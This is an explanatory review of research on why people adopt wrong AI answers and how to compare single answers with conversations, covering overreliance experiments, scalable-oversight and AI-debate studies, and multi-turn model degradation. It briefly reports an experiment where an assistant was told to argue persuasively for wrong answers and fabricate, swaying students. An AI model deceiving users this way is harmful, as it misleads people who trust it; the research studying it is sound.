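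This affects the total harm more than the overreliance rate. In Study 1, access to the assistant added 25.2 points when it was right and took away 14.3 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant of accuracy *p*, access would change their score by

25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*)

points. That comes to zero at an accuracy of about 36%. At 50%, people gain about 5 points, and at 95% they gain about 23. So even in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people did slightly better with the assistant than without it. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

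The overreliance rate could be higher or lower outside the laboratory. It could be higher because a reliable assistant gives people fewer chances to become suspicious, so they may check it even less. But the planted errors in the puzzles were unusually easy to believe, which could have raised the rate in the laboratory. Each was the mistake that most tempts human solvers, and participants would probably have been quicker to reject an answer of 40 cents for the ball. Language models make both tempting mistakes and strange ones. The film details were also so obscure that people without AI got only about 27% right, so participants knew little that they could check a confident reply against.

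Participants also had little to lose. A wrong answer cost ten cents in the film experiments and a missed bonus in Study 3 of the puzzles, while a tenant who gives the wrong notice might owe an extra month's rent. Small sums helped in both sets of experiments, so larger ones might help more. But the puzzle experiment paired payment with immediate feedback, which most real tasks don't provide. In the film experiments, which tested money without feedback, people with AI still got at least three quarters of the questions wrong.

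The exact rates shouldn't be applied to everyday use. But in both the puzzles and the film questions, most people who saw a specific, confident, wrong answer adopted it, and access to such answers made people feel surer of themselves. This happened even though one kind of error was easy to check and the other was nearly impossible to check.

### The dispute over "System 3"

Shaw and Nave think these results call for a change in the theory of how people reason. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that takes place in an AI. Its output can inform a person's own deliberation or, in cognitive surrender, replace it. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw argues that AI advice differs from human advice because it covers every field, is always available and "carries few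 markers of doubt".

*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) accepts the experimental findings but rejects System 3. It regards cognitive surrender as ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. Its authors expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce much the same results. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its errors, and the paper replies that trust probably predicts deference to any authority.

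They also find the name contradictory. People surrender to something outside themselves, so an AI they surrender to can't also be one of the systems of their own mind. This objection somewhat weakens Shaw's claim, in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that System 3 "brings AI into the human cognitive architecture", but the measured behaviour would be the same under any name.

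An experiment could settle whether people defer to AI more than to other people by giving some participants the same replies from a human adviser, but none of the puzzle or film experiments did this. Marcoccia and colleagues point to older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, far less than their own participants seem to have moved. But people often know something about the subject and have an opinion before they hear advice, whereas few participants can have known what Monica drives. Study 3 of the puzzle experiments offers a partial test, since someone who follows advice because it seems reliable should follow it less after learning that it was wrong. Participants rejected errors much more often with feedback, which fits ordinary advice-taking quite well, although payment may explain part of the change.

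Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues prefer System 0, a theory that all four of them have helped develop. It treats AI as a layer that selects and arranges information before a person starts thinking, as when a search engine puts an AI summary above the results or a navigation app presents one route as the one to take. With enough use, they argue, this layer becomes part of a person's thinking and brings in goals that its makers chose. They call this cognitive colonization and describe it as a theoretical construct that no experiment has yet cleanly isolated.

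They cite an experiment in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did, and take it as a sign that AI has become part of how people think. If that result holds more widely, it also counts against their first objection, that a confident human adviser would have the same effect as the chatbot.

They also object to System 3 because Shaw and Nave studied people who chose to consult a chatbot, while AI increasingly acts before anyone asks. In the last film experiment, which tested one version of this, people declined to answer almost as rarely when they had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically. But the experiment only covered answers displayed next to a question, not the earlier filtering that System 0 mainly concerns, where the AI influences which questions and options a person considers.

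## Why people stop checking

The planted-error experiments count how often people adopt wrong answers, but they don't explain why people fail to check them first. Part of the explanation is that checking takes time and, with a good assistant, usually finds nothing wrong. A check pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, *L* the loss from an error that stays in, and *c* the cost of checking. (In the earlier formula for a pair's score, *c* was a repair rate. Here it is a cost.)

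Suppose an error costs the user $40, and a check takes $1.50 worth of time and catches half of all errors. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a check saves $1 on average, less than the time is worth. If one in five is wrong, it saves $4. The break-even point is an error rate of 7.5%. The tenant with the lease has far more at stake. If a wrong notice period costs a month's rent of $1,200, and reading the lease takes $5 worth of time and settles the matter nine times in ten, the lease is worth reading if the assistant gets more than about one in 200 such letters wrong.

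Users don't know *q*, so they have to guess it. Someone who thinks 2% of the answers are wrong expects a check to save 40 cents and skips it. If the true figure is 20%, each skipped check costs them $2.50 on average.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) suggests how such a gap can arise. In its experiment, 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. They learned from experience within a task, but changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief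 on new evidence, requires. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its output.

Suppose a user is as confident in a 2% error rate as if they had seen one mistake in 50 answers, all about grammar. They move on to legal letters, where the true rate is 20%, and see two mistakes in the first ten. By Bayes' rule, their new estimate should be 3 in 60, or 5%. Someone who adjusts half as much would estimate 3.5%. Both estimates are still below the 7.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the $40 example, even though the user found out about both mistakes. People who don't check may never learn that an answer was wrong, in which case their estimate doesn't change.

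### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Mazes require no special knowledge, and the researchers could make checking harder by using bigger ones.

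When people saw only the AI's suggested answer, they adopted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake. The line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone was hard. Writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it adopted a wrong answer.

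The fourth study varied the benefit by paying its 114 participants one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They adopted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, but drawing the route made a bigger difference than multiplying the pay by fifty (2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models). In the last study, people gave up pay in exchange for an explanation, about 2 cents more per maze for a drawn route than for a written one.

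Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking. Their results support this well for mazes, but a route drawn through a maze also shows whether the answer is right, because it either reaches the exit or hits a wall. A language model can explain a wrong answer with no visible flaw, as when the tenant's letter wrongly gives thirty days' notice in good legal English. Reading such an explanation takes little effort but may be unlikely to expose the error.

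Saving effort also can't fully explain why people stop checking. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. People without AI said they had done their own internet search for 93% of the questions, while people shown answers from an AI search engine said they had done so for 19%. Yet people with the AI took longer per question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.6) and got fewer right (64% instead of 74%). The AI answered only four of the eight questions correctly, which explains the lower score but not the extra time.

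Many of these participants probably thought they were checking. On roughly two thirds of the questions, they said they had based their answer on reading the sources the AI linked to, but they opened a link on only about one third. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

### How wording and length affect doubt

A user who can't check everything has to choose which answers to check, and the wording of an answer is a poor guide. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older language models, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal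 probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information, missing from the explanations, about which answers were doubtful.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanation. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the nine-word ones. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and an expert might well find a flaw in a 100-word explanation that they would miss in a nine-word one.

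Expressed certainty also had a strong effect. "I am sure" produced more confidence than "I am somewhat sure", which produced more than "I am not sure". Assistants could in principle use such phrases to show people what to check, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) finds that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which leads people to rely on wrong answers.

Under the checking rule, users may have no reason to check an assistant that sounds equally sure of every answer. Suppose it gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and that, as before, an uncaught error costs $40 and a check costs $1.50. If all the answers sound equally sure, each check is worth only $1, so a sensible user checks none of them. If the assistant sounds doubtful about ten answers, and those ten include four of the five errors, checking each of the ten is worth $8, while checking any other answer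 is worth about 22 cents. A sensible user then checks only the ten doubtful answers, which fixes about two of the five errors.

Kim and colleagues tested doubtful wording directly. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the share of questions people got right:

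| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

On these yes-or-no questions, the overreliance rate (how often people accepted a wrong answer) fell from 67% to 52% when the assistant expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Both kinds of doubt appeared at random, so they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. Even when a wrong answer contained no expression of doubt, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw any. A few admissions of doubt seem to have made them warier of the assistant as a whole. They were also less inclined to use it in future, which gives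 companies a reason to prefer confident wording.

More detailed signs of doubt can make people rely on the AI more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 192 people that displayed an AI's uncertainty about medical questions as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Scoring the steps made them search the web and open links less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps people took the unshaded words as confirmed, and took the scores to mean that someone had already checked the steps.

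Fluency is harder to test on its own, since nearly everything a modern assistant writes is fluent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that people perceive a mind behind coherent text much as they see faces in clouds, which they call linguistic pareidolia. People who sense that the author understands the subject may feel less need to check, but the paper is a review and doesn't measure this. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). Participants reached decisions faster with a language model than with ordinary search, but they had trouble spotting the model's mistakes because nothing in the text indicated which facts were reliable.

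False confidence also occurs without AI prose, though. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less confident with a model's explanation than with retrieved evidence.

### Seeing the answer before forming a view

A user who reads the assistant's answer first may never form a view of their own to compare it with. Researchers test the effect of order by giving everyone the same information and changing only what comes first.

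In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to imagine buying each of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People considered the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

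These were opinions, with no right answer, so the experiment can't show that anyone relied on the AI too much. It does show that reviews read after an early AI answer can still change people's minds. Similarly, a tenant who reads the letter before the lease may still notice the sixty days.

Results are mixed for doctors' and vets' diagnoses, which can be right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment with the X-ray, and the others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

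The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it tended to make them less accurate. But the radiologists who saw its output first were only slightly more accurate than the others, because they also followed its mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings, as we would expect from the checking rule when an error is very harmful. Committing to a diagnosis first didn't take more time overall.

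*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025), a randomized trial with 70 doctors, found no clear harm from seeing the AI's answer first. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% on written cases. Those who first answered on their own scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% after. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better by about 9 points. The AI alone scored 87%, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped.

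The trial also raised the possibility that the AI had anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A user who types in their own view first may therefore get a less independent second opinion.

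*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier studies, which found that people decide faster, feel more confident and anchor more on the AI's answer when the AI goes first. Experts who commit to an answer first tend to use the AI's advice less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Forming a view first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general, so whether it helps depends on how good the advice is.

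### A failure of reasoning or sensible deference

Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" suggests that people give up reasoning they ought to do. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues see the same behavior as ordinary deference to an authority, which is sensible if the authority usually knows better. These experiments can support either interpretation.

The case for deference is strongest where people had only their own judgement to set against the AI's. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. So out of every 100 answers they changed, they replaced about 39 right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 33 of the 61 wrong ones. Random guessing among the other three options would have corrected only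 about 20, so participants knew something, but not enough for their changes to improve accuracy overall. The checking rule leaves out the risk that a check will turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Rejecting a wrong answer often doesn't help either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 low-confidence questions, on which human judgement should matter most. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The paper treats the 61% as a sign of overreliance, which fits the usual definition, but most people who accepted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong without it.

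Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal chooser, who takes the AI's answer if the person's own prediction adds nothing to it. For example, someone who has no idea what colour a football kit was in a film can do no better than copy the AI, unless they can look it up or decline to answer.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had both an AI and the web mostly relied on the AI, although it was the weaker source. The AI was right half the time, while people without it scored 74%, mostly by searching the web.

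A defender of deference can reply that nobody told these people how bad the AI was, and that they had good reason to expect better. The figures partly support this. Access to the AI added 10.6 points when it was right and took away 31.7 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, access would start to help once the assistant was right about 75% of the time, and at 95% it would add about 8 points. The same calculation for Shaw and Nave's puzzles gave a break-even accuracy of only 36%. The difference makes sense, since people with a search engine have more to lose by relying on an assistant than people struggling with a puzzle alone.

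Deference can also explain why people in the maze studies checked more when the pay was higher, and why the AI didn't much sway the radiologists on life-threatening findings. People who had stopped thinking should have responded less to the stakes. But deference to a reliable source doesn't explain why a 100-word explanation inspires more confidence than a nine-word one when the extra words don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It also doesn't explain the order effects, because someone who weighs an AI summary and a set of reviews by their reliability should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first.

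The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate how often people check from which answers they check, since someone can be right to trust an assistant in general but bad at spotting its wrong answers. Deference explains fairly well why people seldom check, given what they believe about the assistant. The reasoning errors mostly affect which answers they doubt and how they form those beliefs.

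Better assistants make the first problem smaller and may make the second one worse. As *q* falls, it takes more checks to find each error. With the figures from the first example, finding and fixing one error costs *c* ÷ (*q* × *d*), which is $15 when 20% of answers are wrong, $60 at 5% and $150 at 2%. A user who loses $40 per error is right to stop checking once the error rate falls below 7.5%. But a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors easier to notice. If they are also subtler, so that a check catches a quarter of them instead of half, the cost at 2% doubles to $300.

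If 2% of answers are wrong, someone who checks every answer and catches half the errors finds about one mistake per hundred checks. From the other 99, they learn that checking is a waste of time. That is reasonable for small matters, but people who carry their beliefs from one task to the next may also stop checking the lease. At a 2% error rate, reading the lease before posting the letter would still save the tenant about $22 on average, for $5 worth of time.

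## How experiments compare one answer with a conversation

A tenant who doubts the thirty days in the letter can read the lease or keep talking to the assistant. Researchers can test whether talking helps by comparing how often short and long conversations in chat logs end in a right answer, but this comparison can give the wrong result even when every answer has been graded perfectly.

Suppose people ask an assistant 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and usually keep going when the question is hard:

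| | One turn | Several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) |
| All questions | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 59 of 100 right (59%) |

Conversations with several turns scored higher than one-turn conversations on both easy and hard questions, but 21 points lower overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Most one-turn conversations were about easy questions and most longer ones were about hard questions, so the overall scores mainly reflect the difference in difficulty. If each column had equal numbers of easy and hard questions, one-turn conversations would score 65% and longer ones 72.5%.

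Logs rarely record how hard a question was, and even sorting by difficulty wouldn't make the comparison between one-turn and longer conversations fair, because people decide whether to continue after reading the reply. Suppose 100 people send the same request and 70 get a right answer. Of the other 30, 15 notice the error and continue, and nine of those end up with the right answer. Then 70 of the 85 one-turn conversations (82%) end with a right answer, compared with 9 of the 15 longer ones (60%). Continuing fixed nine errors and caused none, but the longer conversations look 22 percentage points worse.

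### The reanalysis of an Anthropic experiment

This problem affects a well-known experiment on whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) compared how people alone, a model alone, and people chatting with the model answered the same questions. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. On both sets, people with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, and they scored up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

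The experiment was small. Five people worked on each set, and the researchers left out one from each because that person did far better alone than the other four. A larger problem is that no group saw just one answer without being able to reply, so the experiment can't show whether the conversation produced the gain. A person could outscore the model without asking any follow-up questions. Suppose someone knows 30 of 100 answers for certain, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 alone and copies the model's first reply to the other 70, they score 30 + 49 = 79, nine points above the model.

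Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that something like this happened on MMLU. They reanalysed the conversations and found that right answers followed an average of 4.52 user turns and wrong answers 5.60. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. The difference was larger in a replication (3.61 turns against 5.80). The story questions showed almost no difference (4.53 and 4.54), which fits their explanation, since few participants would have known the stories in advance.

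These averages don't show that extra turns did harm, because participants could finish quickly when they knew the answer and had reason to keep asking when they didn't, as in the table above. The published tests pool all the questions. Four people answered each question, so comparing longer and shorter conversations about the same question would remove the differences in difficulty, but it wouldn't separate the effect of talking from the effect of having doubts.

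Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5. They received tips on cross-examining the model, based partly on what Bowman and colleagues thought had worked. The model had answered three of the four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after the conversation, slightly but clearly below the model's 75%. People no longer outperformed the model when they had little knowledge of their own to add.

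The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it, compared with 75% for the AI.

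After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A second wave of participants showed the same pattern, although they earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who finds a source for one claim in the explanation may take it as support for the whole answer.

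That is plausible, but these errors were GPT-4's own, not planted at random as in the puzzle experiments. The questions it got wrong may be ones where web pages are misleading too. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%, though their scores ranged from 50% to 90% and the researchers recruited them separately.

### Controls for what else changes

A longer conversation usually differs from a single answer in several ways at once, and each difference needs its own control:

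| What may differ in longer conversations | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The tasks are harder | Use the same tasks with and without a conversation |
| The users are more motivated | Assign people at random, and account for those who drop out |
| The user spends more time | Give both groups the same time |
| More facts and arguments come up | Put the same material into a single message |
| The model gets another chance to be right | Compare with fresh attempts at the same request |
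| People's ratings drift on their own | Add a group that has an unrelated conversation |

Random assignment prevents systematic differences in tasks and users between the groups, but not differences that the researchers build into the two formats. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 420 students either chatted with an assistant or read a one-line hint from it. The last question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Students adopted the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint.

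The hint only named an answer, while the assistant in the chat gave reasons, was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make things up. The 25-point difference could come from the back-and-forth, the arguments or both. Testing a single message containing the full argument would help separate the two effects.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 903 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then discussed it with GPT-5.2, some read a single message in which the model responded to their reasons, and some chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 14.6 points after the discussion, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat.

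The unrelated chat matters because the experiment only included people whose first rating was 50 or higher. Some of them had probably given an unusually high rating that day and would have given a lower one the second time anyway (regression to the mean). After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the discussion's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The discussion therefore may or may not have added to the effect of the single message.

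Dropouts could have distorted this comparison. About 5% of people left during the discussion, compared with less than 1% in the single-message group, and those who stay through a long chat may be more open to it. The result was nearly the same when Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, with effects of 12.5 points for the discussion and 10.3 for the message.

Even this experiment doesn't equalize time, and the difference can be large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two models changed political opinions 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message did, or roughly 10 points instead of 7. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one minute. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) has a similar imbalance, because its chatbot group had to debate for at least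 ten minutes, while the comparison group read a statement and could search the web. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found static messages and live conversations about equally persuasive.

Overall, live conversation seems to change people's views somewhat more than a single message does, but it is unclear how much of that difference is due to taking turns. A larger change is also not necessarily a better result. The change usually brought people closer to the truth in the conspiracy experiment but took them further from it in the experiment with the hints.

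Random assignment also supports causal claims only about differences between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which everyone had a conversation, people who exchanged more messages were slightly less likely to adopt the assistant's answer. Long conversations may have made them more sceptical, or sceptical people may have argued for longer. We can't tell which because, as with the chat logs, nobody assigned the number of messages.

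### Reading a debate or taking part in it

Experiments on AI debate come closer to isolating what a person's own questions add. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them. In static debates the judge read a finished transcript, and in interactive ones the judge could question the debaters along the way. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This surprised the researchers, since judges who can ask questions can steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps the opposing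 debater had already raised most of the objections a judge would have thought of.

Debate beat consultancy in both formats, so hearing the other side helped whether or not the judge could speak. Recchia and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect. In their first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They did about as well overall as the other half (73% and 69%), but they were right more often when the model's original answer was wrong.

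A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), asked people to choose twice between two statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. Between the two choices, some people read a debate and others had a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the consultant.

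Measuring beliefs first keeps researchers from crediting a debate with knowledge that people already had. But the two groups started ten points apart. With two options, a group at 41% will drift towards 50% if its unsure members guess again, so part of the 16-point rise may not come from the debate. The final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, give a more cautious estimate of the advantage. The people who improved were reading finished transcripts, so their gains didn't depend on asking questions.

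### Giving the model the same facts in one message or several

People say different things in a conversation than they would write in one message. So to study how turns alone affect the model, researchers replace the person with a program that sends a fixed set of facts, either all at once or a few at a time. The multi-turn gap is the fall in the model's score when the same information arrives over several turns.

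*BayesBench* (2026) uses this method with posts in which someone describes a quarrel, and the model judges whether that person was in the wrong. In one version, the facts arrive one per turn, and the only reply between them is "Noted." In another, a simulated user works the same facts into a conversation with the model. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of receiving facts gradually from the effect of what the model says in between. The researchers ask for a verdict after each turn but keep the question and verdict out of the conversation, so they don't affect later answers.

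Testing what happens when users change their minds requires more care, because the new task may be harder than the old one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) therefore compares each conversation with a single message that states the final requirements. If a user first asks for a formal letter and then wants a friendly one, the fair comparison is a single request for a friendly letter. Another control puts the original request, the proposed change and the user's decision into one message, to test whether mentioning an alternative worsens the model's answer even without several turns.

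These simulations control the information very well, but the program starts with everything it will need to say, and real users often don't. The tenant may think of the lease only after seeing "thirty days" in a draft. A single message that includes the lease clause would then contain a fact the tenant found through the conversation. Such a message is a good control for measuring how multiple turns affect the model, but it can hide one of the main ways a conversation might help the user.

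### Fresh attempts and blind ratings

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a wrong answer once and a right one the next time. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations even though the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time and did not clearly contradict itself later. This could be due to chance or to how participants worded their questions.

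If each attempt has probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts is correct is 84%. A conversation in which the user says "try again" after each wrong answer would show the same improvement even if the user's feedback had no effect on the model's answers. An experiment shows that feedback helps only if revised answers are correct more often than the same number of fresh attempts.

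*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with recent models. On one set of specialised reasoning tasks, five fresh attempts solved at most about 14%, while five attempts with feedback in between solved up to 50%, a difference too large to be explained by luck. But the feedback in these experiments can draw on failed tests or the grading criteria, which give the model more information than most users could.

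With much smaller models, starting over can work better than revising. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares three ways of continuing after a program fails: starting over, revising with real error messages, and revising with placebo feedback that contains no useful information. Real feedback did not clearly do better than the placebo. In the two smallest models, placebo revisions succeeded 6 to 7 percentage points less often than fresh attempts, so seeing their own failed program made these models perform worse. Without the placebo, the experiment couldn't have separated the effect of useless feedback from the harm caused by keeping the old attempt in view.

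Methods that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that a model that writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times, has to run seven times. In the small models the paper tested, taking the most common answer from fresh attempts worked better than this process when both used the same amount of computation.

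Letters and reports rarely have a most common answer, so researchers ask people to rate the drafts. The raters shouldn't know which draft came first, because they may expect the later one to be better. Noy and Zhang did something similar when they mixed raw ChatGPT output with participants' texts. Blind rating shows whether a later draft is better, but researchers can't tell whether the conversation improved it unless raters also see fresh drafts made without the conversation. If researchers count only the best of five fresh drafts, they assume that the user could have picked it out.

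When the task is to review a text, researchers can plant errors and count how many are found instead of rating the result. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) hides 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and has Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The model reviews each piece once, in two connected rounds, or twice independently. In one version of the connected rounds, it also sees the author's answers to its questions, to test whether they help or anchor it. The independent reviews make it possible to tell whether any gain from the connected rounds comes from the exchange or just from looking twice. The paper finds that the connected rounds brought no improvement over a single review.

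## How a conversation changes the model's answers

Language models usually do worse when they get the same facts over several turns than in one message. In the best-known test, from 2025, average scores fell from about 90% to 65%. Some newer models have nearly closed this gap on short programs, but in 2026 tests their scores still fell a lot on other tasks.

### What the model reads at each turn

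A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from the text. Each time the user sends a message, the chat program gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies, and the model continues that text. The model therefore works partly from its first answer when it writes its second.

Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and the model answers three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That's eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that solves the problem again from the start gets this right, but one that patches its earlier answer might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add the 1.2 hours it takes to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. This ignores the melting during the extra time.

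The tenant's letter could go wrong in the same way. After the tenant types in the sixty-day clause, the model may correct the notice period but keep the move-out date it calculated from thirty days.

### One instruction in pieces

The snowball problem comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split it into five pieces: when Jay will be ready, the snowball fight with his sister, the 20 an hour, the goal of 60 and the melting. They prepared 600 instructions like this. A language model proposed the pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and each later one adds a detail. The models then received every instruction in three forms:

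- Full: the original text in one message.
- Concatenated: all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Split: at most one piece per turn. Another language model plays the user, chooses the piece that best fits the conversation and rewords it.

Laban and colleagues gave the tested model no warning that more details would follow. When they split an instruction into pieces, the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. They ran each instruction ten times in each form on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

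They put the average at 90% for full instructions and 65% for split ones, but their detailed results show a steeper fall. These are the averages of the 15 models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python programs | 72% | 66% | 51% |
| Database queries | 88% | 81% | 36% |
| Commands to other software | 90% | 89% | 51% |
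| School maths | 87% | 86% | 60% |

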